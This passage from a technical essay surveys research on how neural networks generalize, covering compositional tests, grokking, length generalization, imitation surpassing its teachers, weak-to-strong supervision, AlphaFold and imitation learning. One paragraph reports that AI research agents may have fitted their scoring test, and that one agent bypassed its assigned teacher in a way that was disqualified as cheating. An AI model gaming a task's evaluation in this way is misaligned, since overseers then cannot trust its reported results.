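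In the last two tests, the training data included "turn left" or "jump" only as a command by itself, but included every combination of the other verbs. The action LTURN still occurred in many answers, such as the one for "walk left", but JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". The network's internal representation of "jump" was far from those of "walk" and "run", so what it had learned about "run twice" didn't carry over to "jump twice". After Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 percent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 percent.

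Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". The networks failed on long commands partly because they ended their output at the wrong point. When the experimenters forced the output to be the right length, the best accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent, but accuracy on the longest commands, which need 48 actions, was only 22.8 percent.

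The training data for the "jump" test also fit a language in which "jump" is an irregular verb, so passing the test requires a preference for treating verbs alike. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network to have that preference. In most of their experiments, each training example had its own invented language. The input contained some instructions in that language with their translations, followed by a new instruction that the network had to translate. Because word meanings kept changing, memorizing them didn't help, and the network had to learn to infer meanings from the translated instructions and recombine them.

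Lake and Baroni compared the network, a standard transformer, with 25 people. Each person studied 14 instructions and then answered 10 new ones. People gave exactly the right output 80.7 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent when the right output was longer than any they had studied. The network scored 82.4 and 77.8 percent, with no further changes to its weights. The scores are close partly because the training targets deliberately included human-like errors at about the human rate. The most successful network made no errors when it always gave its most likely answer.

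On SCAN's "jump" test, networks trained in a similar way had an error rate below 1 percent. For this test, training repeatedly swapped the meanings of words of the same type, which taught the networks to treat verbs as interchangeable. By the time they were tested on "jump", handling a word with an unfamiliar meaning was itself familiar. The benchmark results cover new words and word combinations, but not new sentence structures.

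### Which combinations must training include?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used plain feed-forward ReLU networks and no such special training. Each of their tasks combined a few modules from a larger stock. With three modules, the correct output for an input x was

y = Ω max(0, z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + z₃Θ₃x),

where each Θ is a module's table of weights, each z sets the strength of a module, and Ω is the same for all tasks. (Each module also had constants, omitted here.) The network received x and a description of the task, and had to produce y. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and more than 900,000 ways to choose six from 32, so memorizing every combination soon becomes impractical.

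When each task combined three of 16 modules, the networks' predictions accounted for 95 to 100 percent of the variation in the correct outputs on combinations left out of training. This was true for six ways of describing the task, including English instructions and a few worked examples. Performance improved with more training combinations and larger networks, and the number of training combinations needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations.

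A larger network can also memorize more, so it wasn't obvious that size would help it generalize. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can represent the general rule with a number of units that grows linearly with the number of modules, while memorizing the combinations takes a number that grows exponentially. They suggest that training tends to find the simpler solution, but they haven't proved that gradient descent must find it.

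A network generally can't learn a module that never occurs in the training combinations, and performance also dropped when a few modules were rare. Making a few modules especially common did no harm. The training combinations also have to mix the modules. If the modules form two groups and no training combination includes modules from both, several different rules can fit all the training data but disagree about combinations across the groups.

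Colours and shapes show why mixing helps. Suppose a network represents an object by adding a list of numbers for its colour to a list for its shape. Then

blue ball = blue cube + red ball − red cube,

so three combinations determine the fourth. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations determine all 100. Red cubes and blue balls alone would not determine what a blue cube looks like, however many pictures of them the training data contained. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that image networks come to represent concepts in this additive way when training covers more combinations, and that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. Large pretrained models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have only part of this structure.

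The "jump" test in SCAN violates the mixing condition because "jump" never occurred with another word in training. That helps explain why a few dozen combinations helped so much. But nobody has a list of the modules that make up language or photographs, so it is hard to check whether a training set covers them. The image generators that Redhardt and colleagues tested still failed on many prompts that combined several familiar things.

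### Addition on a clock

High scores on new combinations don't show how a network gets its answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out in detail for one small problem in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with the count starting again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. Each number had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes just before 58.

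The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call such delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights and found a trigonometric algorithm. The network turns each number a into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2π/113 times a whole number k. It combines two positions using the standard identities, such as

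cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). For 100 + 20 and c = 7, a + b − c is 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest possible. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high. Adding up the scores for five values of k widens the gap, because wrong answers that score well for one value score worse for others.

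When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's calculations, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. The algorithm had developed gradually while the network still relied partly on memorized answers. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero during training, then eliminated the memorized answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the late improvement didn't occur.

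*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports a similar trigonometric solution in an even simpler network. By contrast, infinitely wide networks whose tangent kernel stays fixed don't show the late improvement on such problems. This fits the evidence that much of what a network learns is in the changes to its kernel.

Averaging the answers to similar examples would not have worked here. Judged by raw inputs, the training pairs most similar to 100 + 20 have either the 100 or the 20 in the same place, and none of them has the answer 7. The network has learned a rule, but only for a fixed range. Each of the 113 numbers appeared in training with dozens of partners, so every withheld pair combined two familiar numbers. The number 500 has no input unit, so the network can't receive it.

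### Carrying the one

Writing numbers as strings of digits removes that restriction, but a network may then learn a separate procedure for each position. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez found that transformers do multi-digit addition in parallel streams, one per digit, with different algorithms for different positions. Such a network may have no procedure for a tenth digit if its training sums had only nine. Similarly, what Marcus's copying network learned about nine digits didn't transfer to the last one.

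Longer problems can also require more steps than a network can do in one pass. Units in the same layer work at the same time, so a calculation that needs the result of an earlier one has to happen in a later layer. If each step takes one layer, a network with 40 layers can do 40 dependent steps. It can't solve a problem with 1,000 such steps in a single pass unless there is a shortcut that needs no more than 40.

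Long addition seems to be such a problem. To add 478 and 256, one starts on the right with 8 + 6 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. Next, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so one writes 3 and carries 1 again. Finally, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 completes the answer, 734. In 999,999 + 1, the carry passes through every column, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the inputs.

Addition, however, has a shortcut. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more creates a carry, and one whose digits sum to 9 passes on any carry it receives. A carry therefore reaches a column if some column to its right creates one and every column in between passes it on. Units that take input from many columns can check all these cases at once, so a few layers are enough for numbers of any length if the network gets wider as the numbers get longer. Transformers get wider in this sense because they apply the same weights to every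 token, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain why networks fail at long addition. Other problems, such as running a program in which every step depends on the one before, don't necessarily have a shortcut.

Writing out the steps removes the limit in either case. A language model can write "8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1", and its next passes can read the carry instead of recomputing it. If it writes at least one token per column, a sum with 1,000 columns gets at least 1,000 passes, each through all the layers. Each step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and short training sums can include all of them.

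The model still has to find the right digits in a much longer text, and it has to be extremely reliable. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 37 percent of sums with 1,000 steps will be completely right.

### How far does length generalization go?

Models trained without intermediate steps often do very poorly on longer problems. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports results for sequence problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, with moduli from 2 to 100. Models were trained only on final answers, with maximum lengths of 5 to 30, and tested at twice their training length. None scored above 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance.

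*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that standard transformers also struggle with longer binary additions unless the input includes labels showing which digits belong together. Its experiment uses numbers of fewer than 20 digits for training and 20 to 60 digits for testing. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

A design that suits the problem can do much better. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a network on additions of length 16 and reports 100 percent accuracy at length 1,000,000. The network learns one small convolutional rule, which updates each position from its neighbours, and repeats the rule until nothing changes. The designer built in the assumption that all positions are alike, as with the convolutional layer that copied odd numbers, and also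 assumed that information only has to travel between neighbours. Because the number of repetitions isn't fixed, the whole system isn't a feed-forward network in the strict sense.

A system can follow a rule and still make mistakes. The people in the instruction-learning experiment got about a fifth of their answers wrong, which doesn't show that they had learned no rules. Wei's argument that any accuracy below 100 percent on a task like addition proves a network hasn't learned the rule at all therefore sets too strict a standard.

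Wei also claims that changes to transformers, including step-by-step output, at best double or triple the length they can handle. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) presents a counterexample. Its transformers tracked the effect of a series of moves, writing out intermediate states. When exactly one move led from any given state to any other, as with turning a dial, training on short series gave nearly perfect accuracy on much longer ones. The models handled only a fixed multiple of the training length when many moves could have the same effect on a state, as when different shuffles of cups take a ball from the first cup to the second. But when a trained model labelled problems of twice the length and then trained on its own labels, its range grew, and after several rounds it matched the results for the easier kind of problem.

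Training on related tasks can also help a network solve longer problems. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers learned addition with the digits in reverse order, alongside tasks such as adding each pair of digits without carrying, or marking where the carries occur. When the training examples for these other tasks were longer than those for addition, the models could often add numbers as long as those in the other tasks. Results varied noticeably with the random seed, so this method isn't dependable yet.

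More training can make a language model worse at handling texts longer than those it trained on. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), models trained with weight decay handled such texts best after 12,000 to 28,000 steps, and then deteriorated. Models trained without it peaked at 44,000 steps, where they scored 55 percent higher on a standard test of long texts, but their accuracy had dropped to almost half its peak by the end of training. Weight decay had helped the network that learned clock addition, so a preference for small weights can help with new combinations but hurt performance on longer inputs. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, substantially reduced the deterioration.

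Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analysed how much data a transformer with limited numerical precision needs to generalize to longer inputs. They found that using longer training examples can be exponentially more efficient than using more of them.

Models trained for step-by-step reasoning still become less accurate as problems get larger. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, a family from early 2025, on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem size, as it would if each step had a small, fixed chance of going wrong. Larger models could solve larger problems, but with diminishing returns. An exponential decline is smooth, with no sharp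 drop at the edge of the training data, and reducing the error per step allows models to solve longer problems. If each step in the earlier example were right 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of sums with 1,000 steps would be right.

### A puzzle that is too easy

Networks can also fail on problems that differ from their training data without being harder or longer. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned by predicting the next token in a million texts, each of which listed the 16 squares of a randomly scrambled board, then the moves a conventional program used to solve it, then a full stop.

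The trained model solved 99.9 percent of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It had trained on about 0.00001 percent of the more than ten trillion solvable boards, so it can't have memorized the solutions.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right answer was to output the full stop immediately. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities above 97 percent.

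Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably didn't include any. These easy boards are still within the support of the training distribution, because the training source could have produced any solvable board. Their parts were also familiar, since every tile had been in its correct place on many training boards. But the model hadn't encountered a starting board with nearly all the tiles in place at once.

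Every training solution passes through a position one move from the end, so the model was trained on the final move a million times. But that position always came after a long list of moves, never as the starting board. The model probably learned how to finish a solution without connecting this to a starting board that is nearly solved, a connection that a person who understood the goal would make at once.

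The experiment shows that a model can score 99.9 percent on random tests and still fail on the easiest case. A few thousand nearly solved boards in the test set would have exposed the problem. The model is tiny and had only one teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that large language models have the same gap.

### Working longer than in training

For a language model that reasons in writing, extrapolating can also mean making good use of more steps than it took in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this "compute extrapolation". Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task in training, including the training that rewards correct answers. The model extrapolates in this sense if it gets better results with a million tokens than with 100,000. The same criterion applies to the number of AI agents working on a task together.

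A single unusually long training task would spoil this definition, so Tillman uses a threshold N, chosen so that 99 percent of the computation in training went to tasks that each used at most N computation. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain above N divided by the gain that the trend below N would predict. If that trend predicts a gain of 10 points from N to 10N and the model gains 5, the slope is 0.5.

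Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 couldn't make use of more computation than they had used in training. He thinks AI companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. It is probably easier in fields such as mathematics or computer security, where a model can recognize partial progress. For many tasks, Tillman expects the limit on this ability to be extremely high, or absent.

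The public evidence is indirect, because outsiders don't know how much computation each task used in training and so can't locate N. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models from successive release periods. In every period, performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens, which counts against the idea that models in general can keep improving without limit. The largest useful number of tokens has grown over time, which could be because models got better at extrapolating or because companies trained newer models on longer tasks. The companies could test which explanation holds for their own models by marking N on a graph of performance against computation.

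## Can a network surpass the people or programs that supplied its examples?

A network could add numbers far longer than any in its training data and still be no better at addition than the teacher that supplied its examples. One argument that a network can't surpass its teacher is that training penalizes every departure from the examples, even one that corrects a mistake. A network that imitates its teacher perfectly will therefore make the same mistakes just as often.

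Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a theorem in *Transcendence*. Their network trains on an unlimited supply of questions, each answered by an expert picked at random from a group. If the network minimizes the usual loss for language models, it learns the average of the experts' answer probabilities. For example, if one of two experts answers A 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the network gives A a probability of 60 percent. Sampling answers from these probabilities gives the network an average score equal to the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's.

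The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier example of the hundred surveyors, because a network can average their estimates. Chess moves can't be averaged, so a program that plays chess has to pick one. The proof requires both that the program picks according to the learned probabilities and that the choice of expert is unrelated to the question. But the program can pick in other ways, and in practice the choice of expert is usually related to the question.

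### Taking the most common answer

Programs that run language models usually have a setting called temperature, written τ. They raise the probability of each possible output to the power 1/τ, then rescale the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely output approaches 1.

Suppose the players in a large group each find the best move in a position 60 percent of the time, and otherwise play one of four bad moves, equally often. A network trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 60 percent and each bad move 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, it plays no better than they do. At 0.5, it finds the best move with a probability of

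0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 90 percent,

and near 0 it practically always does. It then beats every player in the group. The best move doesn't even need a majority. A probability of 20 percent would be enough if no other move had more than 10.

Now suppose that in another position 60 percent of the players make the same mistake, and only 40 percent find the best move. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the network's chance of playing the best move from 40 to 31 percent, and near 0 the network almost always makes the mistake. Always choosing the most common move therefore removes scattered errors but makes the network repeat any error that most players share.

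Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, it would do so by always giving its most likely answer. This is close to a restatement, but it shows that success depends on how the experts' errors are distributed. Even a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes responds at random is enough, because the random responses rarely coincide.

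To test this, Zhang and colleagues used an archive of about a billion human games from the chess website Lichess, where the average player is rated around 1500. They trained separate models on games between players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500. Each model was a transformer with 50 million weights that learned to continue the written record of a game. It never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. The researchers rated the models by their results against three low levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

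At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded these rating limits only at low temperatures. The table shows how temperature affected the moves of the model trained on players rated below 1000.

| Temperature | Played Stockfish's first choice | Played one of its top three | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
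| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 40.0% |

Winning chances improved by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This small average gain probably raised the rating so much because avoiding a few blunders can decide a game.

The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The stronger groups' moves did vary less in positions common enough to compare. The blog post *Transcendence*, by Zhang and Malach (2024), adds that Maia 1, an earlier program trained on players rated 1100 to 1200, also plays at around 1500. The similar ratings of so many of these programs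 suggest that removing scattered blunders leaves weaknesses that amateur players share. Small size and playing without a board may also have limited Zhang and colleagues' own models.

Their results show that an imitator can beat the individuals it imitates, but not that it can find a move none of them would have considered. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of novel solutions.

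### What the training data must contain

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this mechanism skill denoising. It requires sources who answer the same questions but make different mistakes. To test it, the researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each believed some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text by these experts. With 100 experts who each had 20 percent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

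Skill selection works even when people share misconceptions, provided that they write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly but only 30 percent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 percent. If specialists wrote four fifths of the texts in each field, a model that imitates these texts scores

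0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent

in both fields, without lowering the temperature. If both people had written equally often about both fields, the model would score 60 percent, like its sources. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if the average of

(score of a − score of b) × (a's share of the texts − b's share)

over the test questions is positive. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In their experiments, simulated experts who each knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts were enough for near-perfect accuracy, as long as there were many of them and they mostly kept to their subjects.

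In the most demanding type, skill generalization, the model answers questions that none of its sources could. One person may know which country a town is in, and another may know that country's official language, while neither knows the language of the town. A model that has learned both facts could combine them. According to Abreu and colleagues, this is possible only if the facts share a common structure and the training data contain enough varied examples of combining facts.

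This worked much less well. They trained a model with a billion weights on single facts, along with 80,000 examples of two facts combined by an expert who knew both. On questions that needed facts from different experts, it scored 34 percent, while simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type could score 20 percent. Rephrasing the single facts in different ways raised the score to 37 percent. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60 percent, because no expert knew both facts, but each step then needed only a fact that some expert knew.

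Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery". In all their experiments, each separate fact was already present in at least one source. A model that succeeds in these ways can contain more knowledge than any single source, but that doesn't show it could derive something that was missing from all of them.

### Learning chess from an engine's answers

A single strong teacher is harder to surpass than many weak ones. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish, which plays by searching through many possible continuations, had a twentieth of a second for each move. This produced 15.3 billion examples and required about 8,900 days of computing time on a single machine.

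The largest network trained on these examples had 270 million weights. It takes a position and a possible move and, in a single feed-forward pass, estimates the chance of winning. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without looking ahead at the opponent's replies. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't rely on memory.

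Against people on Lichess, the network achieved a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level, though in clearly won positions the program consulted Stockfish to avoid switching between different ways of winning. The training positions came from ordinary players' games, but the network didn't learn from the moves those players chose. It therefore wasn't imitating them, and the relevant comparison is with Stockfish.

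The network's rating of 2895 isn't comparable to the 2713 of its teacher, Stockfish, because Stockfish earned its rating against a different group of opponents, other programs. Against programs, the network was rated 2299. It was also rated 2299 in a tournament that included both, where Stockfish was rated 2711. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 412 points lower should score about 9 percent of the available game points against the stronger player. The network also solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish.

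The teacher, Stockfish, could itself be improved. Its tournament rating rose to 2935 when it spent about the same total time on each position but divided it differently between the moves. So the training data contained errors that the network might have averaged out, but the network added larger errors of its own. Part of this shortfall was avoidable without looking ahead. A network from the program Leela Chess Zero, trained by playing against itself, reached 2418 this way in the same tournament, although it also received the earlier moves of the game. Ruoss and colleagues expect that their method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the engine that supplies the answers.

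### Strong students of weak teachers

A student can have advantages that its teacher lacks, such as greater size or earlier training on other data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task, had it label new questions, and then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student closes:

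(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75, and the same large model trained on correct answers 90, the student has closed half of the gap.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they closed more than 40 percent when the teacher was not much smaller than the student, and almost none when the teacher was tiny. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students typically closed only about 10 percent.

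The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when the teacher was much weaker, the student often became more accurate early in training and then less accurate as it fitted the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that perfectly fitting unlimited labels would close none of the gap, as the ceiling argument implies. The students improved on their teachers because they fitted the teachers' labels imperfectly. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Adding a term to the loss that rewards a student for confident answers, even when they contradict the teacher, raised the typical share of the gap closed from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

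A student can fit the right answers more easily than the wrong ones when it is unable to reproduce its teacher's errors. For example, if a student can only draw straight lines and its teacher's answers wobble around the correct line, the student averages out the wobble. But if the teacher's line is too steep, the student's will be too. Li and Cai (2026) analyse this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for learners whose outputs depend linearly on the labels. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but a student of one set has an error of 3 and a student of the other has an error of 6. They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is always enough to tell which kind of teacher one has, so someone has to supply at least a few correct answers.

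In large language models, the student's advantage seems to come mainly from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of two language model families, saved at different stages of pretraining. Early versions failed to beat their teachers, and the ability appeared abruptly later in pretraining. Using a simplified mathematical model, they prove that further progress then stalls at a level set by the teacher's systematic errors.

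Burns and colleagues caution that their student models had already been pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so the weak labels may only have drawn out abilities the students already had. The students therefore surpassed the model that labelled their examples, but they may not have surpassed the people who wrote their pretraining text.

Studies of simpler networks show that a student doesn't always need pretraining to surpass its teacher. In these networks, the first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that a wider student's error can scale as the square of its teacher's, so that reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization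 in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a student's error can fall with more data as fast as theory allows for any method, even if its teacher's error doesn't fall at all. These students have no outside knowledge of the task and improve on their teachers only by filtering out errors.

More labels from the teacher don't necessarily help the student surpass it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies students with the same capacity as their teachers and stresses that an intermediate number of labels is important. It cites experiments on language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually erased the student's lead, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

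A student can also do worse than its teacher when the data is unfamiliar. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak teacher on ordinary photographs, then trained a student on the teacher's labels for photographs distorted by noise, blur or other means. The student did worse than the teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. Training the student on several teachers at once, while it learned how much weight to give each, made it considerably more robust.

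The best recent result comes from methods that AI systems found. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a pair of small language models and closed 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five more days, found a method that closed 97 percent. The copies could repeatedly check their ideas against a score based on correct answers, so some of this gain may have come from fitting that test. The method also closed 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on programming, neither of which the copies had worked on, but it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.

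One copy found that the strong model's most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the model always give that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic disqualified this as cheating because the model was supposed to learn from the teacher. Choosing the most common answer is also how the chess models surpassed the players whose games they learned from.

### AlphaFold and answers from measurement

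The teachers in these experiments all had to do the task themselves. For many tasks, a measurement can supply the answer instead. A network that forecasts the weather, for example, can train on records of the actual weather rather than on past forecasts, so no forecaster's skill limits it.

One example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Its training examples came mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined, mostly with X-rays. The scientists who supplied these examples could measure a structure but generally couldn't predict it from the sequence. In a 2020 contest on structures that laboratories had not yet published, AlphaFold 2's typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with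 2.8 for the next best method.

John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had trained AlphaFold 2 partly on its own predictions. They used a trained version to predict about 350,000 protein structures that nobody had measured, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network of the same design on these and the measured structures. The new network was more accurate than one trained on measured structures alone. This resembles a student improving on a teacher of equal size, except that the student also learned from measured structures.

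AlphaFold's accuracy depends on how much is known about a protein's relatives. It receives the protein's sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across these relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little with more than about 100.

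Proteins that can switch between two shapes are a harder test. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues reported in 2024 that versions of AlphaFold found both shapes for 35 percent of such proteins that were probably in the training data. They found both shapes for only one of seven proteins whose switching was not represented in that data, even after about 280,000 attempts. AlphaFold predicts structures far better than the people who supplied its examples, but it is much less reliable for proteins that behave unlike those examples.

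## Could correct answers be supplied for everything a general intelligence must do?

AlphaFold 2 could learn from correct answers because laboratories had spent decades measuring protein structures. No similar archive exists for running a company or curing a new disease, and according to the specification claim, none could exist for everything a general intelligence must do.

One could claim that training a general intelligence on correct answers alone is impractical, or that it is impossible. Impossibility is much harder to defend, because a machine with finite inputs and a finite lifetime can face only finitely many situations. One can therefore imagine a table that lists each situation with the best response to it. For a machine that reads texts of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. If several responses are equally good, a row can give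 each of them a probability. If the right response depends on earlier events, the situation can include the machine's whole history.

Nobody will ever build this table, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But it shows that input-output pairs can describe any behaviour, including that of a general intelligence. Deutsch's point that a thinker creates and revises its own objectives doesn't change this, because the thinker's past is part of the situation. The difficulty is finding someone or something to supply the answers, and Deutsch is right that nobody could fill in all the rows beforehand. In 1900, for example, no one could have written general relativity in its row.

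### What each kind of feedback requires

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe how engineers taught machines to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart using two kinds of feedback. Instructive feedback gives the correct action, while evaluative feedback only rates what the learner did. In the 1960s, Widrow and Smith used supervised learning, with instruction from a teacher who could already balance the pole. Michie and Chambers gave their program, BOXES, only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. Producing that signal doesn't require knowing how to balance a pole.

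A learner that receives only evaluative feedback has to explore. Barto and Dietterich explain that one can recognize a name in a telephone directory on sight, but can't recognize the better of two options without examining both. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with 2,000 random problems, each offering ten options with different average rewards. A learner that always chose the option with the best rewards so far averaged about 1 point per try, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best option in only about a third of the problems, because it gave up on good options after low early rewards. A learner that chose at random a tenth of the time usually found the best option. Instructive feedback would have made this exploration unnecessary, because a single correct answer per problem would have identified the best option.

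An engineer can turn any supervised task into a reward task by giving higher scores to answers with smaller errors. Barto and Dietterich point out that there is no general way to do the reverse, since a score doesn't specify the correct action.

Sutton and Barto's practical objection to instruction was that examples must be both correct and representative of the situations the learner will face. Correct examples are hard to get when few or no people can do the task well. Barto and Dietterich mention master-level chess and the control of a national power grid, where people find it easier to score an attempt than to make a good one. Representative examples can be hard to get even from a perfect teacher, because a learner's mistakes lead it into situations the teacher never encounters.

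### How mistakes compound

Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a good human driver. If it makes a mistake and its right wheels leave the road, the recordings don't show how to get back, because the human never let this happen. The car may then leave the road completely. Barto and Dietterich note that this can happen even if the network is right in 99.99 percent of the situations the human encountered.

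Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. A simple worst case shows why. Let the task have T steps, and let the network make a mistake with probability e at each step as long as it is in situations familiar from the expert's recordings. After its first mistake it is lost, and every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps. The probability that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most e, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

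e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of eT². For e = 0.01 and T = 100, this gives 50.5. The exact expectation is about 37, because the network has often gone wrong already by the later steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the network would make only one per run on average.

A later mistake can also cancel an earlier one. Suppose a learner must alternate between outputting 0 and 1, and does so by reversing its own last output. One mistake puts it out of step, and the next puts it back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula that fits this case. With the same e and T, it gives about 29 wrong outputs.

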